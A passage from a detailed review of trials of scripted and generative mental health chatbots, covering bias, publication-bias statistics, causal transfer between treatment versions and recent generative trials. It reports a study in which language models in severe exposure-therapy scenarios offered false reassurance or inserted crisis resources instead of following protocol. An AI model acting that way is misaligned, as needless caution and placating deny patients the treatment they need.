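A high-risk rating indicates possible bias but not its size. One way to estimate the size is to analyze only the better trials. For psychotherapy, Cuijpers and colleagues found that this reduced the average effect from 0.77 to 0.62. For apps, Linardon, Torous and colleagues report in *Current evidence on the efficacy of mental health smartphone apps* that the effects persisted after they removed small and higher-risk trials. Sohn and colleagues' pool is too small for this check because only four trials would remain.

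Dropout could bias the results in either direction. More than half of the trials that Feng and colleagues reviewed lost over 20% of the chatbot group. In the first Woebot trial and the XiaoE trial, the control groups lost far more people than the chatbot groups. If the control participants who left were doing badly, those who stayed make the control look too good and the trial understates the chatbot's benefit, but if they left because they felt fine, the trial overstates it.

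In the XiaoE trial, the chatbot's advantage over the ebook depended on how the researchers analysed the data. After one week, it was 1.0 points in the main analysis, 1.5 points when they filled in missing scores by a different method, and 1.8 points when they counted only people who had followed the protocol. When they assumed that the missing students had done slightly better than predicted, the advantage was still significant at one week but no longer significant at one month.

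Many trials also involve the people who built the chatbot. The paper by Fitzpatrick and colleagues lists Woebot Labs among its authors' affiliations. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Chatbot for Anxiety and Depression in University Students* (Klos, Escoredo and colleagues, 2021) compares the chatbot Tess with a book about depression and lists X2AI, the company behind Tess. In the XiaoE trial, the chatbot's development team wrote the software that assigned students to groups.

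Developers have good reasons to run the first trials of their own product, and none of this implies misconduct, but they also choose the control, the outcomes and when to publish. RoB 2 has no separate category for who made the program. Sohn and colleagues tested six possible explanations for differences between trials and Feng and colleagues tested seven main ones, but neither compared developer-run trials with independent ones, so these reviews don't show how much developer involvement adds to the average effect. Developer involvement doesn't guarantee a flattering result. The MYLO trial didn't produce one, although its team included researchers who had worked on the program from the start.

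### Missing trials

Publication bias is hard to measure because the evidence for it is missing by definition. Most methods look for traces in the published trials. A small trial needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if journals and researchers favour significant results, the small trials that get published will tend to show large effects. Egger's test checks for this pattern by fitting a line through the results:

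*g* = *a* + *b* × *SE*

Here *SE* is a trial's standard error, which is larger in small trials. If *b* is clearly above zero, effects are larger in small trials than in large ones. The intercept *a* is the effect the line predicts for a trial so large that it has no sampling error.

Sohn and colleagues found a clear slope for depression (p = 0.002) but not for anxiety (p = 0.098). Standardised effect sizes can produce a false positive here, because the usual formula for *SE* includes *g*, so a large effect has a slightly larger standard error. Sohn and colleagues therefore ran a modified test that avoids this problem. It was also significant for depression, but the reported p of 0.007 doesn't match the reported *t* of 2.28, which corresponds to a p of about 0.03.

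A slope can also have causes other than publication bias, since small trials may recruit people with worse symptoms or supervise them more closely. Sohn and colleagues also warn that the test is less accurate when results vary as much as theirs do. Still, Feng and colleagues found the same pattern for depression (p = 0.02) in an overlapping set of trials. They then used trim-and-fill, a method that estimates which trials are missing and adds mirror images of the unusually positive ones. It added none, and they concluded that the bias was negligible. This is somewhat reassuring, but trim-and-fill is also unreliable when true effects vary widely.

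Du and colleagues, by contrast, report that publication bias had a negligible effect on their 15 studies. Their Egger test was not significant (p = 0.40), but it had very little power. The slope was 1.59, with a standard error of 1.74. Taken literally, that slope implies an effect of 0.47 in a trial of about 45 people and 0.15 in a trial of about 400. The intercept was −0.008, which Du and colleagues treat as further evidence against bias because it does not differ significantly from zero. In this kind of regression, though, an intercept near zero means that the expected effect in an enormous trial is close to zero. The estimate is far too imprecise to show whether chatbots work, but it doesn't rule out bias.

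The two reviews therefore don't really conflict. Sohn and colleagues detected a pattern across 38 trials, while Du and colleagues had too few trials to detect one. Their searches also differed. Du and colleagues checked trial registries and Chinese databases, which may have turned up some less visible studies, while Sohn and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed papers in English.

Du and colleagues' other argument is a fail-safe N of 920. This is the number of unpublished studies with zero effect that it would take to make the combined result lose significance. The classic formula, by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, is

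*N* = (Σ*Z*)² / 1.645² − *k*

where *Z* is each study's effect divided by its standard error and *k* is the number of studies. By convention, a result is robust if *N* exceeds 5*k* + 10, which is 85 for 15 studies. It sounds impressive that 920 studies would have to be sitting in drawers, but the number is weak evidence for several reasons.

Fail-safe N assumes that the unpublished studies have an average effect of zero, but their average may well be negative. It also considers only statistical significance, so the average effect could shrink from 0.3 to 0.05 and remain significant. Because the formula adds the *Z* values before squaring them, *N* grows roughly with the square of the number of studies, even if each one is unconvincing.

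The figure of 920 also looks too high for 15 studies. It would require an average *Z* of about 3.4, so a typical study would be significant at p < 0.001, which is hard to reconcile with pooled p values of 0.01 for depression and 0.07 for anxiety. Du and colleagues extracted 40 effect sizes from the 15 studies, and an average *Z* of about 1.3 across those 40 would also give 920. They probably counted several results from one study as separate studies in this calculation, which they avoided in the rest of their analysis.

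None of the three reviews reports a selection model, which would be more informative than Egger's test or fail-safe N because it provides an effect size corrected for publication bias. A selection model assumes that a trial's chance of publication depends on its p value, and estimates that chance together with the true average effect. If suspiciously few nonsignificant trials were published, the model gives more weight to those that were, which lowers the average. Selection models need many trials and can mislead if they assume the wrong selection process.

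Corrections of this kind have lowered effect estimates for psychotherapy. When Cuijpers and colleagues applied trim-and-fill to their psychotherapy trials, the average effect dropped from 0.77 to 0.43. *The effects of psychological treatment of perinatal depression* describes an analysis of 325 psychotherapy comparisons in which the average fell from 0.63 to 0.31 after researchers removed waitlist trials and trials at risk of bias and adjusted for publication bias. If the effect of chatbots on depression shrank by the same proportion as in the second analysis, it would fall from 0.31 to about 0.15, or less than one point on the PHQ-9. This only illustrates the possible size of the correction, because the chatbot trials used a different mix of controls.

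### Which distortions carry over to generative chatbots

Most of these problems have little to do with how a program produces its replies. A waitlist control should exaggerate the benefit of a generative chatbot for the same reason it exaggerates the benefit of therapy. Developers who test their own generative product face the same temptations, and unequal dropout could again bias results in either direction.

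Expectations may well inflate results more in trials of generative chatbots than in trials of scripted ones. A fluent chatbot that seems to understand people gives them more reason to believe in the treatment, and perhaps to answer questionnaires in its favour. The opposite could happen among people who distrust AI. People in the control group can also use ChatGPT on their own, which shrinks the difference between the groups and biases results against generative chatbots.

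Generative models also make better controls possible. Researchers can give both groups the same interface and an equally fluent model, but add therapeutic instructions for only one group. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, which assigned 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires only. This kind of design removes much of the effect of novelty and conversation, so its estimates should be lower than those from waitlist trials. A reviewer who compares these estimates with older results for scripted chatbots could wrongly conclude that generative chatbots work less well.

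Publication bias would probably inflate the estimates, and for now it would be very hard to detect. Feng and colleagues ran Egger's test only on outcomes with more than ten studies, but Sohn and colleagues had just eight generative trials.

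## When evidence about one treatment counts for another

Because there are so few trials of generative chatbots, researchers who write about language models often cite trials of scripted ones. *Mind Companion* (Kamber, Brogna and colleagues, 2026) describes a talking avatar that runs on a large language model and offers acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), a relative of CBT. The paper states that language models already work as therapeutic agents "with demonstrated clinical effectiveness", but its first example is a trial in college students in which Woebot was scripted, and its second is a study of Wysa.

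*The Digital Mirror*, a 2026 paper on generative AI in mental health, lists Woebot, Tess and Wysa among the first generative therapy systems. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026), a paper about language models, opens with the 18 trials that Zhong and colleagues pooled and with studies of Woebot, Wysa and Tess from 2017 and 2018, though it warns that these results hide a lack of clinical testing. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* does point out that most of the chatbots in earlier reviews were retrieval-based rather than generative.

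Some of this is misclassification. But someone could know that Woebot was scripted and still argue that its results are evidence for the efficacy of a language model that teaches the same skills. This is an argument for transfer, the use of evidence about one treatment to support a claim about another. Whether it works depends on what the two treatments share.

### Versions of a treatment

Statisticians who study cause and effect write *Y*(*a*) for the outcome a person would have under treatment *a*, such as their PHQ-9 score after two weeks with a chatbot. The consistency assumption is that if the person gets *a*, the outcome researchers observe is *Y*(*a*). This only makes sense if *a* is a single treatment. If "a chatbot" could mean Woebot or ChatGPT, and the two would leave the same person with different scores, then *Y*(chatbot) has no single value.

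VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, handle this by adding a second term for the version, *k*. Their main example is surgery, where each surgeon is a version. The versions are interchangeable if

*Y*(*a*, *k*) = *Y*(*a*, *k*′)

for every person and every pair of versions, so that each patient would do equally well with any surgeon. Transfer doesn't need anything this strict. If some people do better with a scripted chatbot and others with a generative one, the average effect could still be the same, and a clinic might only care about the average.

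A randomised trial's result is meaningful even when patients receive different versions of the treatment. In a surgery trial, for example, the hospital may choose each patient's surgeon. The trial then estimates the average result of that arrangement, even if nobody recorded who operated. But the estimate applies to that particular mix of surgeons. VanderWeele and Hernan stress that "treatment is better than control" is always a claim about the current way of assigning versions.

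Sohn and colleagues found an average effect of 0.31 on depression across a mix of mostly scripted chatbots. Suppose the scripted trials carry 80% of the weight. An average of 0.31 could then mean that both kinds of chatbot have an effect of 0.31. It could also mean that scripted chatbots have an effect of 0.39 and generative ones have none, or that the effects are 0.20 for scripted chatbots and 0.75 for generative ones. The average alone can't distinguish these cases, and people who seek support from a chatbot today mostly use generative ones, which make up the smaller part of the mix.

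VanderWeele and Hernan also note that the version of a treatment may matter for one outcome but not another. Two chatbots could lower PHQ-9 scores by the same amount but respond very differently to someone who is suicidal, so evidence about benefit can transfer even when evidence about safety does not.

The same two researchers wrote about treatments with many possible implementations in *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011), using "prevention of obesity" as an example. "A chatbot for depression" is about as vague. Even the name of a single generative product can be vague, because each combination of model, prompt, guardrails and settings is a different version of the treatment, and developers can change any of these without changing the name.

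### New people, same program

Researchers have a well-developed method for applying a trial's results to a different group of people. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the answer is

*P*∗(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) · *P*∗(*z*)

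Here *y* is the outcome and *z* is age. The term do(*x*) means that researchers assigned treatment *x* rather than letting people choose it. The asterisk marks New York, and the sum runs over all ages. The formula averages the Los Angeles results for each age group, weighting each group by its share of New York's population.

The subgroup results from Sohn and colleagues show how this would work for a chatbot. The effects on depression come to about 3.2 PHQ-9 points in clinical samples, 1.7 in subclinical ones and 0.4 in nonclinical ones. For a health service whose users are 50% clinical, 40% subclinical and 10% nonclinical, the formula predicts an average benefit of about 2.3 points. For a workplace app whose users are 10% clinical, 30% subclinical and 60% nonclinical, it predicts about 1.1 points.

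Those predictions depend on the quality of the categories. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the formula can fail if *z* is only a proxy for what matters, as when researchers record language skills because they can't observe age. The category "clinical" has this problem, since most of the clinical trials in that review recruited people for something other than depression.

For generative chatbots, the bigger problem is that the formula has the same treatment, *x*, on both sides. Reweighting results from trials of a scripted program by age, severity or country gives a better estimate of what that program would do for other people, but it doesn't estimate what a different program would do. Pearl and Bareinboim draw causal diagrams in which extra arrows mark where two settings differ. The formula relies on there being no such arrow into the outcome, and replacing the program adds one.

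A second formula in the same paper comes closer to what defenders of transfer need. It lets *z* be something that the treatment changes, on the way to the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim use it for two populations, but they also describe predicting one version of a treatment from another as a special case of their theory. With *s* for a scripted chatbot and *g* for a generative one, it becomes

*P*(*y* | do(*g*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*s*), *z*) · *P*(*z* | do(*g*))

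Suppose *z* is whether a person completes the CBT exercises. In a scripted trial, people who complete them have an average PHQ-9 score of 8 at the end, and people who don't have an average of 11. If 60% complete them, the group's average is 9.2. If only 20% complete them with a generative chatbot, because it spends more time chatting, the predicted average is 10.4. These numbers are invented, but a developer could measure the actual completion rate from chat logs in a few weeks, without a new efficacy trial.

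The prediction holds only if the exercises account for the whole difference between the two programs and nothing else affects both the exercises and the scores. Motivation could easily affect both, since motivated people may complete more exercises and also recover faster. A variable like *z*, through which a treatment has its effect, is called a mediator. The arguments about transfer depend on which mediators matter and whether anyone has measured them.

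### Shared skills and a shared relationship

The most obvious mediator is CBT itself. Someone who tells a scripted or generative CBT chatbot about a worry at work should end up writing down the thought, looking for the distortion in it and trying out a fairer one. If this exercise lowers depression scores, it shouldn't matter much whether a person or a model wrote the sentences around it.

Doctors reason similarly about drugs. Statins all lower cholesterol by blocking the same enzyme, so doctors expect a new statin to protect the heart before a long trial has confirmed it. Pharmacologists call this a class effect. In Pearl and Bareinboim's cholesterol example, the drug also affects heart disease by a path that bypasses cholesterol. When a drug has such a path, evidence about others in its class may not apply to it. Cerivastatin lowered cholesterol as other statins do, but Bayer withdrew it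 in 2001 after it caused deaths from muscle breakdown. Chatbots are also harder to sort into classes than drugs, because no blood test shows whether a user has learned the CBT techniques.

The other candidate is the relationship. Many psychotherapy researchers attribute much of the benefit of therapy to common factors, such as feeling understood, expecting to improve and having a plan that makes sense. The best-studied is the working alliance, which combines agreement on goals, agreement on tasks and a bond. A generative chatbot can respond to what a person said, so it may well be better than a script at building this alliance. On this argument, generative chatbots should do at least as well as scripted ones. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, 2026) describes a chatbot based on this idea, which offers validation, reflective listening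 and help with goals, and follows no treatment manual.

Both arguments need evidence that scripted chatbots produce their benefit through the mediator. A mediation analysis estimates how much the treatment changes the mediator (*a*) and how much the mediator changes the outcome (*b*). The product *ab* is the part of the treatment's effect that occurs through the mediator.

The best evidence on skills comes from digital interventions in general. *Processes of change in digital interventions for depression* (Domhardt, Mennel and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 trials with 8,110 participants. The indirect effect was −0.068 for cognitive mediators and −0.037 for behavioural ones, where negative values mean less depression. Both effects are small but clearly different from zero. The review found no significant indirect effect for dysfunctional attitudes, which are close to the core of what CBT tries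 to change. These results support the idea that skills matter somewhat, but they don't show that skills explain most of the benefit.

A companion analysis by Angerer, Mennel and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of change in digital interventions for depression*, covered six other kinds of mediator. The largest pooled effect, −0.098, was for variables about how people see themselves. Much of the evidence for common factors would probably come from emotional, motivational and social mediators, but these had too few results to pool.

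The alliance has more support as a mediator in ordinary psychotherapy. *Mediators of outcome in adolescent psychotherapy and their implications for theories* describes a review of 37 randomised trials, 70% of which found that the alliance mediated the outcome, although only seven of the trials were of high quality. *Working alliance and its link to guidance in an internet-based intervention* examined an internet treatment for depression and found that the alliance did not mediate the effect of human guidance at the end of treatment but did at follow-up.

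The evidence for scripted chatbots is thinner. Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues (2026), in *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention*, studied 117 adults with cancer who used a relaxation app with a rule-based chatbot called Lumy. People who reported a stronger alliance in week 4 had slightly less distress in week 10. The correlation was −0.18 after adjustment for initial distress, age, sex and expectations, or about 3% of the variation in distress. Improvement could also have led to the stronger alliance, because people who had already improved by week 4 may have rated Lumy more favorably.

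Agreement on tasks and goals was related to lower distress, but the bond was not, even though users rated the bond highest. This casts some doubt on the claim that warmer conversation makes generative chatbots at least as effective as scripts. But so many users rated the bond near the maximum that the study could have missed a real link. *Efficacy of a conversational AI agent for psychiatric symptoms* (2026) reports a much stronger association between alliance and improvement among students, but this association doesn't establish mediation either.

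### What a script guarantees

In the first Woebot trial, everyone assigned to the chatbot used the same decision tree. They could skip parts of it or stop early, but Fitzpatrick and colleagues knew what the treatment contained. A generative chatbot's output determines the content and dose at every turn, including whether the user gets an exercise, how long it lasts and whether it continues after the user changes the subject. The user may therefore never receive the part of the treatment that the two kinds of chatbot share.

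*The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, a systematic review, found that only six of 20 studies of generative chatbots explicitly adopted a psychological theory. When no theory or manual specifies the treatment a chatbot delivers, it is hard to say which trials of scripted chatbots would be relevant.

Suhas and colleagues tested whether models deliver a treatment when the situation calls for it. They gave four models 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which the patient retells the trauma in detail and stays with the fear. The models scored 0.91 to 1.00 out of 1 for acknowledging the patient's feelings. But in the most severe scenarios, three of the four scored 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness, and two scored zero for following the protocol. They calmed the patient, offered false reassurance or inserted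 crisis resources. Suhas and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards models for being agreeable and safe in a general sense.

The models did better at CBT exercises in which a patient questions a distorted thought. One model completed 92% of these tasks, and 71% after the researchers made the scenarios more severe. This result is more relevant because scripted chatbots taught skills like these and rarely used exposure. Language models did the scoring and no patients took part, so the study can't show how the models affect symptoms. It shows that a model can sound like a therapist without delivering the treatment, especially when the patient is very unwell. The mildly distressed students in most scripted trials might rarely encounter this problem.

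Sceptics need mediation evidence as well, because leaving out CBT exercises matters little if the exercises have little effect. The comparison of XiaoE with a small-talk chatbot suggests that the content matters, while the similar results for MYLO and ELIZA suggest that it may not. Generative chatbots will make this question harder to answer. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* explains that mediation analysis assumes a single version of both the treatment and the mediator. A trial in which each participant gets a different conversation, and in which "completed an exercise" covers good and bad exercises, fits that assumption poorly.

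Another sceptical argument seems stronger and doesn't depend on mediators. A generative chatbot can affect people in ways that no scripted one did, for instance by agreeing with a user that their situation is hopeless. The scripted trials contain no such conversations, so they provide no estimate of their effects, and knowing how much CBT the generative model delivers would not provide one either.

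### Holding a model to the tested content

On an intermediate view, more of the evidence carries over the more tightly developers hold a system to the content that trials tested. Nearly all of the evidence for a fixed script would apply to a hybrid chatbot in which the model only rephrases the user's problem before the script takes over. Very little would apply to a general-purpose assistant with no instructions about therapy.

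Most therapy products are somewhere in between, and their position isn't always obvious. *AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0* (Held, Pridgen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses several AI agents to lead people through Socratic dialogue, a series of questions that help them examine a belief. The model writes every line but is confined to one technique. Mind Companion searches the ACT literature for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. This doesn't control how the model uses them, so the system is probably looser than its description suggests. Its evidence would also have to come from trials of ACT, but most trials of scripted chatbots tested CBT.

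This view is practical because developers can check how closely a chatbot keeps to the tested content. They can count how many conversations include a completed exercise, have clinicians rate a sample, and put the result into the second formula. It also explains why it isn't sensible to assume as a general rule that chatbots work or that scripted trials are irrelevant.

"In proportion" is the weak part, because there is only poor evidence that people who get more of the content benefit more. The meta-analyses have conflicting results on whether longer programs work better. In the pilot study by Graupensperger, people who used the generative chatbot more did not improve significantly more, but participants were paid to use it for similar amounts of time, so the study could hardly have detected a difference.

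Even if the benefit depends on the dose, half the treatment may not bring half the benefit. If a chatbot starts a patient on an exposure exercise and then cuts it short with reassurance, the patient could end up worse off than if they had never begun. Average adherence also hides the conversations that matter most for safety. A model that follows the protocol 95% of the time may do something harmful in the other 5%, while a script that never departs from the protocol has no such conversations.

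Researchers could test the intermediate view by randomly assigning people to tighter and looser versions of the same chatbot and recording how much of the tested content each person received. Angerer and colleagues recommend this kind of experiment, in which researchers deliberately change a suspected mediator, for digital interventions in general. If the looser version delivered fewer exercises but lowered depression just as much, the exercises would probably not be why scripted chatbots work, and how closely a model follows the script would be a poor guide to its benefits.

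## Trials and outcome studies of generative therapy chatbots

Trials of generative therapy chatbots test a generative system directly, so their results don't depend on whether evidence from scripted chatbots transfers. There aren't many of these trials yet, and they differ in how much of the conversation a model writes, how closely people supervise it and what the control group gets. The claim that generative chatbots work can therefore mean several things.

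### Therabot and the staff behind it

In March 2025, a Dartmouth team led by Michael Heinz and Nicholas Jacobson published the first randomised trial of a generative therapy chatbot, Therabot. The team had been developing it since 2019 and trained it on therapist-patient dialogues based on CBT. Therabot composes its own replies, and if it detects suicidal thoughts, the app also shows a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line.

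The team recruited 210 American adults through ads on Meta's platforms and randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. The Mental Elf reports that 68% had major depression, 55% had generalised anxiety and 42% were at high risk of an eating disorder, so many had more than one problem. Only seven people dropped out in eight weeks, very few for this field. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, then left them to use it as they liked for another four. According to Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, users sent 260 messages on average and spent about six hours with Therabot.

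Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* gives average reductions of 51% in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety symptoms and 19% in concerns about body image and weight. These percentages describe the change within the Therabot group. People on the waitlist improved too, as The Mental Elf's figures for depression show:

| Group | Fall in PHQ-9 after four weeks | Fall after eight weeks |
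|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 6.13 | 7.93 |
| Waitlist | 2.63 | 4.22 |
| Difference | 3.50 | 3.71 |

After eight weeks, the waitlist group had improved more than half as much as the Therabot group, so less than half of the Therabot group's improvement is attributable to the chatbot. The remaining difference, roughly 0.6 standard deviations, is still about twice the average benefit of scripted chatbots, though some of it probably reflects the use of a waitlist as the control.

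Jacobson compared the results to "gold-standard cognitive therapy with outpatient providers". The trial had no therapist group, so this comparison relies on studies of other patients. C4TBH's summary recommends comparing Therabot with an active control and with the same amount of in-person therapy.

Staff also monitored the conversations, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. About 100 active users sent 260 messages each, so staff corrected roughly one reply for every 2,000 messages, which seems low, assuming they caught every bad reply. Counting both kinds of intervention, they stepped in about once for every four people assigned to Therabot, a level of supervision that a company with a million users would struggle to provide. The trial therefore tested Therabot combined with monitoring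 by a research team, and Heinz said afterwards that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health.

### Kai against group therapy

The largest of these trials tested Kai, an Israeli platform that people use through messaging apps. *Efficacy of a conversational AI agent for psychiatric symptoms* reports results for 995 distressed university students, who got 12 weeks of Kai, 12 weeks of group therapy or a place on a waitlist. Compared with the waitlist, Kai lowered anxiety by 2.15 points on the GAD-7 and depression by 1.99 points on the PHQ-9. It also lowered anxiety by 2.17 points more than group therapy did.

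Beating a treatment led by psychologists would normally be much more impressive than beating a waitlist. In this trial, though, group therapy did nothing for anxiety. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, give the average scores for what appears to be the same trial, although they count 977 students:

| Group | Anxiety before | Anxiety after | Depression before | Depression after |
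|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 7.64 | 6.72 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.15 | 7.88 |
| Waitlist | 7.50 | 8.66 | 7.91 | 8.90 |

Anxiety rose by almost exactly the same amount in the group therapy and waitlist groups, so comparing Kai with group therapy adds little to comparing it with the waitlist. Anxiety fell by less than one point among Kai users, and more than half of the gap between them and the other students came from the other students getting worse.

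The comparison is more informative for depression, because group therapy did beat the waitlist, by 1.25 points. Kai beat group therapy by 0.65 points, but the difference was not significant after a correction for testing several outcomes. That is a respectable result for Kai, since the therapy group was offered 18 hours with a psychologist.

It's unclear why the group therapy did so little for anxiety. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), describes groups of 20 students, which is large for group therapy. In HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Shoshani suggests that weekly meetings may not have been enough for some students during a long period of stress in Israel. Both explanations are plausible, and both make this group therapy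 a poor proxy for therapy in general.

Three months after the program ended, Kai users still had lower scores than the waitlist group, by about 2.0 points for anxiety and 1.8 for depression. Most trials of scripted chatbots followed people for less time, but 36% of the students in this trial no longer answered the questionnaires.

The trial tested Kai as a whole, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from text that a model composed. Kai is best classed as a hybrid. Shoshani and colleagues describe it as a set of structured protocols with an open channel for free conversation. Interviewed for *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026), Shoshani called conversation "only one layer" of a platform that also has journaling tools, mood check-ins and short guided exercises. Clinicians review messages that the software flags as risky, and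 a human support team is on call around the clock, according to EurekAlert!.

### The same exercises as a chat and as a PDF

The trial of Limbic Care, a generative CBT app, comes closer to isolating what the chatbot adds, because both groups received the same CBT lessons and exercises. The app's makers recruited 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression and assigned 322 to the app and 218 to PDF workbooks. The app could also talk users through the exercises, chat freely about their problems and, in "guided sessions", identify which exercise would suit them.

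Over six weeks, the app group spent an average of 61 minutes in the app, while the workbook group spent 16 minutes on the PDFs. However, the app group's symptoms didn't improve more. Depression fell by 3.0 points with the app and 2.8 with the workbooks. Anxiety fell by 2.7 points with the app and 3.5 with the workbooks, but the workbook group had started out more anxious, by 0.26 standard deviations according to *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, and there was no difference in the adjusted analysis.

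For depression, a rough 95% interval for the difference between groups runs from 0.6 points in favour of the workbooks to 1.0 points in favour of the chatbot. A large average advantage for the chatbot is therefore unlikely, at least in people like the participants. The trial had no untreated group, so both groups might have improved without any help. If the treatments did help, it was probably through something they shared, such as the exercises or the expectation of getting better.

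Limbic's researchers put more weight on the guided sessions. About 30% of app users completed at least one, and anxiety fell more among those who completed more of them. But users chose whether to do the sessions, and those who did may have been more motivated from the start. The researchers found no significant difference in anxiety or depression between people who completed a guided session and people who had read a fair amount of the workbook, only in how well they coped with work and daily life.

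The trial's safety results were also somewhat reassuring. About 37% of app users and 38% of workbook users reported a new health problem, and the researchers linked no serious event to the app. However, they excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves or others, so the results don't cover the people for whom a bad reply would matter most.

Twelve people in the workbook group had used Limbic Care on their own, since anyone could download it. The researchers excluded them from the analysis, which slightly weakens the randomisation. Few people were affected here, but this problem will grow as generative chatbots become harder to avoid.

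### Trials with no clear effect on symptoms

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, an app built to improve well-being rather than treat illness. Its generative chatbot, Sunnie, asks how users feel and suggests small activities, such as writing down three good things or giving someone a compliment. The researchers assigned 486 undergraduates at three American institutions to the app or a waitlist for six weeks. App users had higher positive mood than the waitlist group, by about 0.33 standard deviations, and did slightly better on loneliness, belonging and resilience. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

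Cachia and colleagues point out that these students weren't a clinical sample and used the app for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week. That is a fair explanation, but the well-being results are fragile because they would not pass a standard correction for multiple tests. The main table lists eleven outcomes, so the correction would require a p value below about 0.005, and the smallest p value for a difference in change over time is 0.013. This correction is strict, though, for outcomes that overlap as much as these do.

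Two trials from mid-2026 are less encouraging. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, published in May, compared CBT from an AI, CBT from peer counsellors and no treatment in young adults. Anxiety fell in both treatment groups, but neither did significantly better than the group without treatment. Excluding three people who had quit made the peer counsellors' advantage significant. This sensitivity shows that the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect of either treatment.

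*Anna vs. Judith*, published in June, tested two AI treatments for social anxiety disorder, one based on CBT and the other on psychodynamic therapy, which looks for the causes of a problem in past relationships and unconscious conflicts. Neither treatment differed significantly from a waitlist on two secondary outcomes, depression and generalised anxiety. The CBT version's estimated effect on depression was 0.27, close to the average for scripted chatbots, so this trial may also have been too small to detect a benefit of the usual size.

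### What the Ash studies cannot show

*Anna vs. Judith* also shows why control groups matter. Generalised anxiety improved by 0.71 standard deviations among people who used the psychodynamic version, but the effect compared with the waitlist was 0.12 and not significant.

The published studies of Ash, a generative therapy chatbot from Slingshot AI, have no control group. Slingshot AI trained Ash on material that includes transcripts from mental health care. *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 305 users. Their average PHQ-9 score fell from 15.5 to 10.8 after six weeks, a change of 0.80 standard deviations, and to 10.2 after ten weeks.

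The study design doesn't justify the word "reduces" in the title. Everyone scored at least 10 for depression or anxiety when they signed up, so regression to the mean would probably lower the average even if Ash did nothing. Users also had to complete at least one follow-up to be counted, so the result excludes anyone who disliked Ash and left within days. Only 305 of the 1,808 user records reviewed met all the criteria. About a quarter of those 305 users were seeing a therapist, and over a third were taking psychiatric medication.

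Hull and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement could reflect natural recovery or a placebo effect, but argue that it is too large for that. They cite an average improvement of 16% in the control groups of psychotherapy trials, compared with about 34% in ten weeks among Ash users. But this comparison depends on the choice of control group. The Therabot trial also recruited Americans through Meta ads, and its waitlist group improved by 4.2 PHQ-9 points in eight weeks, compared with 5.3 points in ten weeks for Ash users. The difference is about one point. This is a crude calculation across two different samples, but it shows how much of the 0.80 could disappear with a control group.

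*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026), a newer study with the same limitation, surveyed 1,284 new users at the start and after four weeks. Life satisfaction, relationship satisfaction, sleep quality and the number of days people left home all improved by 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations. These changes are much smaller than those in the first study. The two studies measured different outcomes, but the changes may also be smaller because users in the newer study didn't need a high symptom score to take part, which left less room for scores to drift back towards average.

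The analysis included only people who answered both surveys, and they were unusually heavy users. The median user logged 39 hours with Ash in four weeks, though this may include time when the app was open but idle. People who used it on more days improved slightly more, but usage explained only about 1% of the variation in outcomes, and feeling better could also have led people to keep using the app.

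Uncontrolled studies can't show whether Ash caused any of its users' improvements, but they are useful for other questions. In the first Ash study, 48% of users belonged to a group whose symptoms barely changed, which an average would not show. Van Swearingen and colleagues also checked for a possible harm by asking whether users felt they had special abilities that others lack, and the average answer stayed the same.

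### What the pooled average contains

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (2025) pooled 14 randomised trials and found an average effect size of 0.30 on problems such as depression and anxiety. The result is barely statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.004 to 0.59. The prediction interval is −0.85 to 1.67, so the next chatbot could do serious harm or outperform most psychotherapy. A range this wide is of almost no help to a clinic choosing a chatbot.

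The reported prediction interval also isn't centred on 0.30, although one would expect it to be. Recalculating it from the variances in the paper gives about −1.0 to 1.6, which leads to the same conclusion.

The average seems to match the 0.31 for mostly scripted chatbots, but the study table shows that it describes something else. Four of the 14 trials had nothing to do with therapy:

- two tested chatbots for practising spoken English, with anxiety as an outcome
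- one used ChatGPT to explain knee replacement surgery to patients who were giving consent
- one used ChatGPT to answer patients' questions about anaesthesia

Nervousness about an operation or an English lesson is a different problem from an anxiety disorder, and a short explanation may be enough to relieve the nervousness.

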